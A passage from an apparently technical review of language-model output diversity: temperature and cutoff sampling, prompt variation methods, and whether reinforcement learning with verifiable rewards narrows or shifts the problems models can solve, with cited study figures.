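A second theorem covers temperature without a cutoff. It assumes a perfect order, a fixed number of valid tokens at each step, and probabilities that fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. High validity then requires a steep fall, which also makes the distribution among the valid tokens uneven. For a string of 20 random digits with 95% validity, the theorem limits diversity to about 0.74^20, or 0.24%. Measurements on strings of two to four digits from Olmo 3 agree with the direction of this result, since longer strings lost more diversity at the same validity.

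Both theorems limit a share, but the number of distinct outputs matters more for best-of-n. There are 10^20 strings of 20 digits, and 0.24% of them is more than 2 × 10^17, so a thousand draws could all be different without contradicting the theorem. The exponential decline therefore doesn't prove that a batch will contain repeats. Temperature alone never lowers a probability to zero, so it changes how many draws it takes to find an output, whereas a cutoff can make the output impossible to draw.

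### The dispute over min-p

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p in their study of repetition across models, with a fraction of 0.1 at temperature 2. Fewer pairs of responses had a similarity above 0.9, but 61.2% were still above 0.8 and 81% were above 0.7. They took this as a sign that changes to sampling are not enough.

That setting allows less variety than a temperature of 2 suggests. If the software applies the temperature first, a token survives only if its original probability was at least 0.1², or a hundredth, of the top token's. If it applies the cutoff first, the threshold is a tenth. In the worked example, the alternatives are about a thousandth as likely as the top token, so the model would pick the top token every time in either case.

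*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* replies that min-p's failure is weak evidence about other methods, especially since nobody had shown that min-p raises diversity. The second point rests on *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), which shares two authors with the reply. It re-analysed ratings that min-p's inventors had collected from 53 people. The inventors' published analysis had left out a third of the scores. After correction for the number of tests, min-p significantly outscored top-p or plain temperature sampling in only one of 12 comparisons, which was for quality at temperature 3. In a second study by the inventors, min-p led only at settings where its own ratings were lower than at other settings.

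This leaves the benefit unproven but doesn't rule it out. Min-p's lead over top-p in rated diversity at temperature 1 was significant before the correction (p = 0.006), and a study with 53 raters could easily miss a modest effect. The logical objection holds either way, because results from one cutoff rule at one setting can't show what other rules or prompts would do.

### How insensitive post-trained models are

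*Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated web page, makes the stronger claim that temperature is "useless" for models trained on preferences, on the grounds that "the distribution is the same at all temperatures".

Taken literally, this contradicts the formula, except where one token has all the probability or all tokens are equally likely. But a small sample can fail to show the change. If a model chooses between two options with probabilities of 99.99% and 0.01%, T = 1.5 raises the rare one to about 0.2%. Ten draws would almost never reveal the difference, but in 1,000 draws, the chance of seeing the rare option at least once rises from 10% to 88%.

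*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides much of the case for insensitivity to sampling settings. They measure a "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is the effective number of choices for the next token. Post-training typically reduces it by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an output it can fall from 12 to 1.2. They argue that changing the sampling settings has little effect because so few tokens are plausible.

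They tested this by comparing accuracy on science and mathematics questions at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.9 and at T = 1 with no cutoff. Llama-3-70B-Instruct dropped from 78.5% to 75.9%, while its base model dropped from 78.0% to 63.5%. They summarise the change for post-trained models as under 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 63.0% to 50.5%, a relative loss of about 20%. The test measured only accuracy and stopped at T = 1, so it doesn't show whether higher temperatures restore variety.

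Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured variety using ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. At T = 0.3, all ten answers fell into a single cluster for 62% of the questions. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced this to 40%, but raising it further to 1.5 reduced it only to 38%. In a separate comparison of individual models, the post-trained Qwen3-14B gave a single cluster for 28.5% of questions and its base model for 1.0%, so post-training causes most of the remaining uniformity. Some of it is harmless, because many of these questions have one right answer.

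In other measurements, raising the temperature also increases diversity to some extent. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single cluster generally declined as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.2. With 15 outputs per prompt, *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that diversity kept rising up to T = 2. But in *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), instruction-tuned Qwen models wrote much less varied comments on news stories than the base models did across the temperatures tested. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on style.

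A higher temperature can even reduce variety. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), conversations between models generally ranged most widely at intermediate temperatures. At T = 2, separate runs of some models were unexpectedly similar, possibly because later replies have little to build on in an incoherent conversation.

Average accuracy can hide temperature's effect on best-of-n. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature because easy problems dominate the average, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer differed noticeably. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports small differences over a narrower range for a version of the same model trained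 with reinforcement learning. With 256 draws, it solved 58.3% of 120 competition problems at T = 0.4, 61.4% at T = 0.6 and 59.1% at T = 0.8.

### When a higher temperature is worth it

For a single problem, the best temperature doesn't depend on n. Whatever n is, the chance of at least one success rises with p, the success rate of a single draw, so the temperature that gives the highest p is best for one draw and for a thousand. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, also derives when p goes up. Give each output a score equal to its log-probability at T = 1. If temperature acts on whole outputs, ln p changes with T at a rate of

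(average score of all outputs − average score of correct outputs) / T²,

with both averages taken at the current temperature. Token-by-token temperature obeys a similar but messier formula. Heat therefore helps while correct outputs are less probable than the model's typical output, and hurts when they are more probable. As T rises, nonsense drags down the first average, and eventually further heat does harm.

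Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models on code, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Nearly every problem had a single best temperature. For some problems, that temperature was zero, and any randomness only introduced errors. For the rest, the success rate rose with temperature to a peak, then fell towards zero.

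Suppose a problem has a success rate of 0.001 per draw at T = 1 and 0.003 at its best temperature. Then 1,000 draws at the best temperature are equivalent to about 3,000 at T = 1, and the chance that 1,000 draws include a correct answer rises from 63% to 95%. If raising the temperature further lowers the success rate to 0.0002, 1,000 draws are equivalent to 200 at T = 1, and the chance falls to 18%.

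One temperature usually has to serve a whole set of problems, and the best choice then depends on n. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their Codex models was about 0.2 with one draw and 0.8 with a hundred. With more draws, the easy problems are solved anyway, so the result depends on the harder ones, which often benefit from a higher temperature. This is only a tendency, since Jeong constructs a set of problems for which the best temperature falls as n grows.

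Orly and colleagues calculate that the choice of temperature matters mainly for problems that need close to n draws for a 63% chance of success. When n is 1,000, this range is roughly 300 to 6,000 draws. At any sensible temperature, the model nearly always solves easier problems and almost never solves much harder ones.

Another option is to mix temperatures, since different problems have their highest success rates at different temperatures. When Wu and colleagues pooled the draws from all their temperatures, they solved 7.3 percentage points more problems than with 1,024 draws at T = 0.6, averaged over four small Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. But the pool contained about 12 times as many draws. A fairer comparison used Qwen3-4B on one competition with 30 problems. There, 13,312 draws at a single temperature solved no more problems than 1,024 (ignoring answers that a judge model classified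 as guesses), while the pool solved two more (6.7 points).

Some of the apparent differences between temperatures are also due to chance. Wu and colleagues describe a problem that the model solved twice in 1,024 draws at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. Even if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 draws would contain no correct solutions about one time in seven. Orly and colleagues, with far more data per problem, found that the best possible mixture of temperatures was only modestly better than a single temperature tuned to n.

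All these results assume a verifier that rejects nonsense, so a bad draw wastes only one sample. A reward model, however, may give nonsense a high score. If raising the temperature widens the spread of scores among wrong answers, the formula of Yano and colleagues implies that wrong answers overtake correct ones at a smaller n.

Much of the waste comes from raising the temperature at every step, when only a few steps have more than one plausible continuation. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, instead encouraged variety only among the common opening tokens of a model's reasoning. Without retraining, this recovered part of the coverage that fine-tuning had removed.

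## What varying the prompt recovers

A type of output that is almost absent under one prompt can be common under another. Spreading a batch of draws over several prompts samples from a mixture of their distributions, whereas changing the temperature only reshapes the distribution from a single prompt.

Take the search for northerly cities again. Suppose Tromsø has a probability of one in a million when the prompt asks for a random city in the world, and one in 100 when it asks for a random city in Norway. A thousand draws with the world prompt find Tromsø 0.1% of the time. With 500 draws on each prompt, the chance is

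1 − 0.999999^500 × 0.99^500,

or 99.3%. The world prompt alone would need about five million draws to do as well.

In general, if prompt j gets nⱼ draws and gives the type a probability of pⱼ, the chance of finding it is

1 − Π (1 − pⱼ)^nⱼ.

Splitting n draws evenly over K prompts is at least as likely to find a given type as n/K draws on the prompt that produces it most often, and never more likely than all n draws on that prompt. Reach therefore depends on the best prompt in the set for each type. Mixing prompts lowers the chance of finding types that only one of them produces, compared with using that prompt for every draw. If a city has a probability of one in 1,000 under the world prompt and zero under the Norway prompt, splitting 1,000 draws evenly between the two lowers the chance of finding it from 63% to 39%.

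Naming Norway in the prompt also supplies part of the answer. A user who doesn't know where to look could ask for five cities from each of 200 countries, in separate draws. That would find Tromsø 4.9% of the time, still about 50 times as often as with the world prompt. A Berkeley thesis, *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models*, describes SimpleStrat, a method in which the model itself divides the possible answers into groups before sampling from each.

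Giving every prompt a fixed share of the draws is safer than picking a prompt at random each time. If one of ten prompts always produces the wanted type, one draw per prompt is certain to find it, but ten random picks miss that prompt 35% of the time.

### Which draws stay independent

Researchers have tried several ways of varying the prompt, and some of them make the answers depend on one another.

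| Method | What the model receives | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | the request in different words each time | independent, from several distributions |
| Persona or instruction to be unusual | the same altered prompt each time | independent, from one new distribution |
| Asking again | the request and all earlier answers | dependent |
| Several answers at once, with or without probabilities | one request for a list | dependent within a list, independent between lists |
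| Ideas first | an idea, then a request to carry it out | independent only if every answer starts from its own fresh idea |

A search succeeds if at least one answer is a hit, so dependence between answers helps when it makes later answers less likely to repeat earlier ones. But the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n then no longer gives the chance of success, because it holds only for independent answers.

### Rewording the request

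Zhang and colleagues compared three of these methods with plain resampling on the 100 prompts they wrote for NoveltyBench. They took eight answers per prompt from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, to match the eight researchers who supplied the human baseline. Paraphrasing the prompt for each draw only slightly increased the number of distinct answers. A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling the model to give every user a novel answer had little more effect.

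*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports a larger test of five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, across 12 topics and 15 models. One rewording only added the word "creative". Another cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The researchers chose all five in advance and collected 50 responses for each combination of model, topic and wording.

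They measured variety partly by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Like the Vendi score, it is the exponential of an entropy over eigenvalues. The poet persona raised the effective rank of the pooled responses of all 15 models from 43.7 to 120.2. Best-of-n normally uses a single model, and the average effective rank for a single model rose from 17.4 to 28.9.

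The number of ideas rose much less. When a language model sorted the responses by their core idea, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 with the plain prompt, 3.99 with the poet persona and 3.97 with the instruction to avoid the usual metaphor. None of the changes was close to significant (the smallest p-value was 0.39). The most common idea, though, fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeller could classify under the strongest rewordings.

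However, the share it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those responses might contain new ideas or just obscure writing, and the researchers did not establish whether quality fell. A test on 12 topics could easily miss an increase of a fifth in the number of ideas. The result is therefore weak evidence against a small increase, and it does not support a large one. It also covers each wording separately. If different wordings tend to produce different metaphors, a mixture of all six would contain more ideas than any one of them.

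### Asking again in the same conversation

The most successful method on NoveltyBench was to keep all the earlier answers in the conversation and ask for a different one. All three models then roughly matched the researchers in variety, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the researchers on utility, which also counts quality.

Matching people in this way is easier than it sounds, because the researchers answered separately and sometimes repeated each other. Two named Maryam Mirzakhani as their Fields medallist, and two rolled a 20 on the imaginary die. A model with its earlier answers in its context can avoid such repeats. For the die, avoiding repeats is a fault, since eight fair rolls of a 20-sided die are all different only about 20% of the time.

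Results for eight answers also may not hold for a thousand. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) tested the method over more rounds of machine translation. The second translation duplicated the first about 90% of the time when the two were drawn independently, but almost never when the first was in the conversation. In later rounds, however, the model repeated earlier translations more often when they were in the conversation than when it drew independently. Someone who wants a thousand answers may therefore do better with many short conversations than with one long one.

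In one test in *ReAPO* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base attempted competition mathematics problems and got a second try in the same conversation if a verifier rejected its first answer. About 1,200 responses sampled this way matched the success rate of 2,048 independent ones. With only a handful of responses, independent sampling was slightly better. Some of the gain probably comes from the verifier's feedback, because the second try starts with the information that the first was wrong.

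Without a verifier, independent draws may be the better choice. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, on 30 competition problems, a majority vote over independent answers was more accurate than asking the model to answer again for up to eight rounds. The vote itself could account for the difference, so this result doesn't show that dependence between answers did any harm.

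### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Asking a model once for a distribution of answers can produce far more distinct answers than asking hundreds of times for a single answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for one travel destination produced only two distinct destinations in total. One request for a distribution, with a probability for each destination, produced 35 destinations at a low temperature and 34 at a temperature of 1. The entropies of these distributions correspond to between 16 and 19 equally likely destinations.

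Zhang, Yu and colleagues developed this kind of request into a general method in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). In a typical prompt, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The model writes these probabilities as part of its answer, and they may not match how often it would produce each joke if asked for one at a time.

The method follows from their explanation that models repeat themselves because human raters prefer typical text. On 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, they estimated the weight that raters give to typicality (the α in the earlier formula for the optimum) at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. If training pushes a model towards the most typical response, the model answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but answers a request for a distribution of jokes with a typical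 distribution, which contains several jokes.

The test used 30 outputs per prompt. The scores below are 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity), averaged over several models, so a higher score means more varied outputs.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Another answer in the same conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
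| A list of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning, then a list with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for a plain list provides between 59% and 89% of the improvement from asking for a list with probabilities. Human ratings of poems and stories showed a different pattern. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters scored the variety of stories at 2.74 for single answers, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, the plain list again provided most of the improvement (1.83, 2.93 and 3.01). These ratings cover only ten topics per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

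Quality fell somewhat with both kinds of list, but it fell less for larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities. It measured the share of possible answers to simple questions that a model covered in a list of up to 100. Llama 8B covered 92.4% when asked for all the answers and 93.8% when asked for them with probabilities. GPT-4o covered 92.8% and 87.2%, respectively. The original *Verbalized Sampling* wording, which goes in the system prompt, did slightly better than a plain request placed there. But both requests did worse in the system prompt than in the user's message, and for GPT-4o the placement mattered much more than asking for probabilities.

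The explanation behind the method implies a limit on how much it can help best-of-n, because a model with a most typical joke may also have a most typical list of jokes. If it returned the same list every time, 200 requests for five jokes would produce 1,000 answers but only five types. Longer lists help with short answers such as cities, but with long answers, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that quality suffers when a list gets too long, so most of the variety has to come from differences between lists.

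### Ideas first, solutions second

Programming problems can show whether extra variety leads to more correct answers. In *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini wrote five solution ideas for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs for each idea. Success rates for individual ideas clustered near 0% and 100%, so success depended mostly on finding a good idea, and repeated attempts at the same idea added little.

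Suppose 2% of a model's ideas for a problem are right, and a program is correct exactly when its idea is right. The chance of getting at least one correct program then depends only on the number of ideas. For 200 programs, it is 15% if the model writes 25 for each of eight ideas and 98% if it writes one for each of 200 ideas.

Wang and colleagues built two methods on this. IdeaSearch has the model write a new idea before each program, which keeps the draws independent. PlanSearch starts from three to six observations about the problem, some of which may be wrong. The model uses them singly and in pairs to derive further observations, and turns each combination into a plan. It then writes a second plan assuming the first is wrong, and converts the plans into code. The table gives pass@200 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

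| Model | Repeated sampling | IdeaSearch | PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

The abstract compares PlanSearch's 77.0% with 60.6% for repeated sampling, but those figures come from different models; for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, the gain is 21 points. PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single draw, because a wider range of ideas includes more bad ones. It also uses more computation per program, though Wang and colleagues report that it still did better with equal computation once the compute budget was large enough. Its programs share observations, so they are not independent, and the usual estimate of pass@200 may be somewhat inaccurate.

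The gain nearly vanished for o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. The model had only nine points left to gain, so this result doesn't show that planning prompts are useless for reasoning models. But the models in the table are from 2024, and a model that already reasons at length may do much of the planning that PlanSearch prompts for.

Springer and colleagues later tried brainstorming on stories, which have no right answer. They had the model list ideas and then write a story from one of them. They also asked for several stories in one context, with an instruction to vary them. Both methods produced more varied stories than direct requests did, but the post-trained Qwen and Llama models' stories were still less varied than those of their base models.

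### Output formats that narrow the choice

Changing the prompt can also reduce variety, even when the change only specifies the format of the answer. Developers often have models answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), Parikh repeated an earlier version of the one-word census with a request for JSON added to each of its 31 prompts. For "Pick a word", the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words from all 44 models fell from 52 to 36.

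Asking for JSON lowered the average surprisal across all the prompts from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Surprisal here measures how unlikely a model's answers are, judged by the other models' answers. Asking for XML had a similar effect. YAML and CSV had no reliable effect overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the models' answers slightly more varied. Forcing the output to be valid JSON during sampling added almost nothing to the effect of asking for it.

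Most of this narrowing was between models. In four tries at a prompt, the average model gave about 1.7 different answers in plain chat and 1.6 in JSON. The change in which answer a model repeated matters more to someone sampling from just one. Parikh asked some of the questions 20 times in each format. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in plain chat and always did in JSON. GPT-5.6 Terra named mango all 20 times in chat and apple all 20 times in JSON.

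These are real examples of the two-prompt calculation. Each format is highly repetitive, but alternating between them yields answers that 20 draws with one format missed. Cerulean may still be possible in chat, since a colour with a 10% probability would fail to appear in 20 draws about 12% of the time.

### Whether changes at inference can address the collapse

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but the paper tested only suppressing reasoning, not varying the prompt. How well the conclusion holds for prompting depends on what kind of diversity is missing.

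*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* acknowledges that the reworded metaphors may have a higher effective rank because their vocabulary and sentence structure vary more. Varied wording is easy to get, and post-training had mostly preserved it. If wording explains the higher rank, rewording restored little of what post-training removes.

The evidence on output types is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Neither going from two destinations to 35 nor matching the researchers on NoveltyBench required training. The model could already produce these types, but the usual prompt seldom elicited them. A weaker version of the conclusion still holds, because prompting has not restored all of the base model's variety. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a recovery of 66.8% in one comparison, and the stories that Springer and colleagues collected were also less varied than the base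 model's. But some of the base model's variety consists of errors, so full recovery may not be the right goal.

PlanSearch's results are the best evidence that prompting can lead to more successes under a scorer. Some of the gain might come from longer planning, which could improve the programs without making them more varied. But Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether pairs of programs used the same idea, and the methods and models with more varied ideas gained more from 200 draws, relative to one draw. This suggests that variety contributed.

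None of these methods can find a type that every prompt in the set makes unlikely. A user who doesn't know which types are missing can't tell from the batch whether the prompts covered them. If the list of countries left out Norway, the other 199 prompts would produce many different cities but almost never Tromsø.

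## Whether lost diversity limits reach or moves it: evidence from checkable problems

Researchers can use mathematics problems with known answers to test whether a post-trained model has stopped finding some correct solutions. They draw a few hundred solutions per problem from the base model and from its post-trained version, check them with a program, and compare which problems each model solved at least once.

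If lost diversity limits reach, the post-trained model should fail on many problems that the base model solved and solve few new ones. If it moves reach, losses and gains should both be common. Finding as many gains as losses would count against the first hypothesis, and finding no more gains than chance would produce would count against the second. If the post-trained model still solves almost all the problems that the base model solved, both hypotheses are wrong.

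Researchers often describe these outcomes as changes in a model's support, which in probability theory is the set of outputs with probability above zero. Language models give nearly every string some probability, so a practical definition needs a fixed number of draws, k. A problem counts as support preservation if both models solve it within k draws, shrinkage if only the base model does, and expansion if only the post-trained model does.

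Checkable answers make the comparison possible because we can treat all correct answers to a problem as one output type. The probability of that type is the success rate of a single draw, and nobody has to judge whether two answers are similar enough to match. The drawback is that a model still counts as solving a problem after it loses most of its ways of solving it.

### Why coverage curves cross

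Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared RLVR models with their base models at up to 1,024 draws per problem. According to Yang's summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the RLVR models did better with one draw, but the base models overtook them with hundreds of draws. On two sets of mathematics problems, at most 1% of the problems were solved only by the RLVR model. The problems it could solve were therefore nearly a subset of those the base model could solve, which is close to a pure case of the limits hypothesis. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, notes that the pattern held across algorithms, model families and kinds of task.

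Curves cross when training makes problems more unequal. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems half the time. After training, it solves one every time and the other 10% of the time. The average success rate with one draw rises from 50% to 55%, but coverage with two draws falls from 75% to 59.5%. For two draws, the average failure rate is exactly

(average failure rate with one draw)² + variance of the success rates across problems,

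so a large enough increase in the variance outweighs a better average. With 256 draws, a problem has an even chance of success at a rate of just 0.27% per draw. Raising a success rate from 20% to 90% therefore has no visible effect on coverage at 256 draws, while a fall from 1% to 0.1% has a large one.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in supervised fine-tuning. They trained two small models on worked solutions for ten passes through the data and drew 100 solutions per test problem. The success rate with one draw kept rising, but coverage at 4 and 32 draws peaked early and then fell. Late in training, the models put most of their probability on a single line of reasoning per problem.

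Dang and colleagues then averaged the weights of a late version with those of the version saved after the first pass. The averaged model recovered nearly all the lost coverage and also did better with one draw, which a higher temperature could not achieve, so accuracy and coverage don't have to trade off. This doesn't prove that the late version still contained the lost solutions, because the early version contributed half of the average. The losses are also relative to an early fine-tuned version, so they don't show that fine-tuning left the models with less reach than the original base models. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on 114,000 varied examples, coverage on competition problems eventually grew more slowly but never fell.

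### Gains hidden in a falling curve

A coverage curve shows only the difference between gains and losses. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with RLVR on about 7,500 problems, making 20 passes with eight draws per problem in each pass. Before and after training, they drew 256 solutions to each of 976 problems from three other sets.

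| | Trained model solves it | Trained model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solves it | 559 (preservation) | 152 (shrinkage) |
| Base model doesn't | 38 (expansion) | 227 |

Losses outnumber gains four to one, and the net loss is 114 problems, or 11.7 percentage points of coverage. The point on the coverage curve would be the same if the model had lost 114 problems and gained none. After two passes, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had missed, but this number fell as training continued.

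Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. A model that solves a problem in one draw out of eight has practically no chance of failing 256 times in a row. More training on that problem can't raise its coverage, but it does concentrate the model's probability on fewer outputs. On two of the test sets, the last 15 training passes raised the average one-draw success rate from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered coverage at 256 draws from 75.2% to 70.6%.

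In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems for which all eight training draws had failed. Coverage at 256 draws rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower coverage. They take this as evidence that RLVR can expand what a model solves.

However, eight failures don't put a problem out of the base model's reach. If the base model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 draws, it will fail all eight training draws 87% of the time. The training never rewarded a correct solution to these problems, since it used only groups of eight wrong ones. It could only push the model away from its usual mistakes, but that may have been enough to make rare correct solutions more common.

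### How much is luck

A problem can count as a gain or a loss even if the model hasn't changed. If a problem's success rate is 0.5% both before and after training, a batch of 256 draws misses it 28% of the time, so it has a 20% chance of counting as a gain and the same chance of counting as a loss. Luck produces gains and losses equally often on average. The excess of losses (152) over gains (38) therefore shows real shrinkage, but luck could account for most of the gains.

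Yuan and colleagues provide a way to check this. If the success rate is unchanged and the two batches together contain c correct solutions, the chance that all of them fall in the later batch is about 1 in 2^c. Of the 38 gains, 21 had a single correct solution and only three had five or more. Of the losses, 32 had at least five correct solutions from the base model.

They add that 68 problems counted as gains at two or more consecutive checkpoints, which they consider much harder to attribute to chance. But every checkpoint is compared with the same base-model batch. If that batch happened to contain no correct answer to a problem whose success rate stays at 0.5%, each later batch has a 72% chance of showing the same false gain.

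Yang accounted for luck by sampling answers again. The study compares 20 released models trained with reinforcement learning, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. The starting models were "thinking" models that already reasoned at length, so the comparison isolates the reinforcement learning stage. Each model answered every problem eight times.

Among 5,400 comparisons on physics problems, 849 were one-sided: the trained model alone succeeded in 392 and the starting model alone in 457. Few of the trained model's apparent gains that Yang checked were confirmed, which weakens the support these counts seem to give the moves hypothesis. Yang first examined 121 cases where the trained model had succeeded and the starting model had finished all eight answers and got every one wrong. With 56 more draws, the starting model solved 87 of them. Another 22 were no longer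 one-sided when both models answered again, and nine differed only in the form of the answer, which left three. A check of 23 other cases found two more, for a total of five out of 144. The similar numbers of one-sided results for the two models also give little sign that reach shrank, though eight draws are too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions.

Models can also reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. Answers in the American AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A varied base model can benefit from such guesses, but a post-trained model that gives the same wrong number every time cannot, so some of the lost coverage may have come from lucky guesses. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* that studies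 which also consider the reasoning have been more favourable to RLVR.

### Token limits and sampling settings

Every draw has a token limit, and an answer that hits the limit counts as wrong, so Yang divides the change in success rate into three parts. Finishing is the part due to answering before the limit. Reliability is the part due to being right more often among finished answers. Reach is the part from problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the same figure with the two models swapped.

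At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang selected problems on which the trained models had an advantage at 4,000 tokens, then scored both groups of models on new samples. The trained models succeeded 68% of the time and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models' rate rose to 80%, so they could already solve many of these problems but had run out of tokens.

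Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. The definition of reach is strict because it excludes problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes left unfinished. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain for most of the models, and about a third for models trained under a limit that their starting model often hit. Counting them as reach would put only ProRL v2 clearly above two points, at 6.7. That model was trained for an unusually long 3,000 steps.

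The sampling settings can also make a solution look lost when the model still assigns it a reasonable probability. Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, as did Zhou. Suppose a solution depends on a token with a 20% probability at some step, and the favourite token has the other 80%. Temperature 0.6 lowers the 20% to 9%, which leaves the token available. If training has already halved the token's probability to 10%, the same temperature lowers it to 2.5%. The favourite then has 97.5%, so top-p removes the alternative (assuming that the software applies the temperature first), and no number of draws with these settings will include it. Some of the measured shrinkage could therefore disappear with a higher temperature and no cutoff.

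### Which problems drop out

Zhou argues that the losses fall on "boundary" problems, which the base model has under a 10% chance of solving in one draw but more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 draws. At a success rate of 1%, a training group of eight draws contains no correct solution 92% of the time. The usual RLVR algorithm, GRPO, compares each draw's reward with the average for its group, so a group of eight failures provides no signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same weights, and the rare solution can become less likely before training reinforces it.

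To test this, Zhou trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems in two ways, with three runs of each. Ordinary GRPO raised the success rate with one draw from 10.2% to 25.1%, while coverage at 256 draws fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The alternative treated problems differently if the base model had failed all eight attempts at them, training on those problems only with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. This raised the success rate with one draw to 29.0% and coverage at 256 draws to 73.0%.

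Zhou reports that, on a separate set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lost 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, and the anchored method lost 91. An appendix gives total losses of 201 and 73 across all problems. The two sets of figures can't both be right for the same 3,000 problems, because the boundary problems are part of the total. GRPO lost more problems than the anchored method in both sets of figures, about seven times as many in the first and just under three times as many in the second.

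Zhou designed the anchoring to preserve existing solutions, but the trained model's coverage was four points higher than the base model's. Training on the other problems probably made some rare solutions common enough to appear in 256 draws. This gain counts as expansion under the definition at k = 256, although the base model might have found the same solutions in a few thousand draws.

### Facts pulled out of the tail

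Reinforcement learning can also make rare correct answers common. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models to answer factual questions without reasoning, rewarding correct answers. They removed test questions that asked for the same facts as the training questions. Accuracy on the Natural Questions benchmark still rose by 13 to 16 percentage points, so training had made the models better at recalling facts they already had.

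One or two draws after training did about as well as 16 to 32 draws before it. The gap was much smaller at 256 draws, because the untrained models could usually find the same facts with enough attempts. Training also made the correct answer the model's top choice on 6% to 13% of the questions that the model had initially got wrong and whose correct answer had never appeared in 128 draws. The models may already have been able to produce these answers before training, since an answer with a probability of around 2% can fail to appear in 128 draws.

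The hardest questions were also the most useful for training. Questions whose correct answers had never appeared in 128 draws made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the improvement from training on all the data. Correct answers occasionally turned up during training, and the reward then made them more common. On SimpleQA, where the models started at only 4% to 5% accuracy, training hardly helped.

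For these facts, post-training moved correct answers from the tail of the probability distribution to its centre. The curves don't show how many other facts, if any, became harder to recall.

### Before and after fine-tuning

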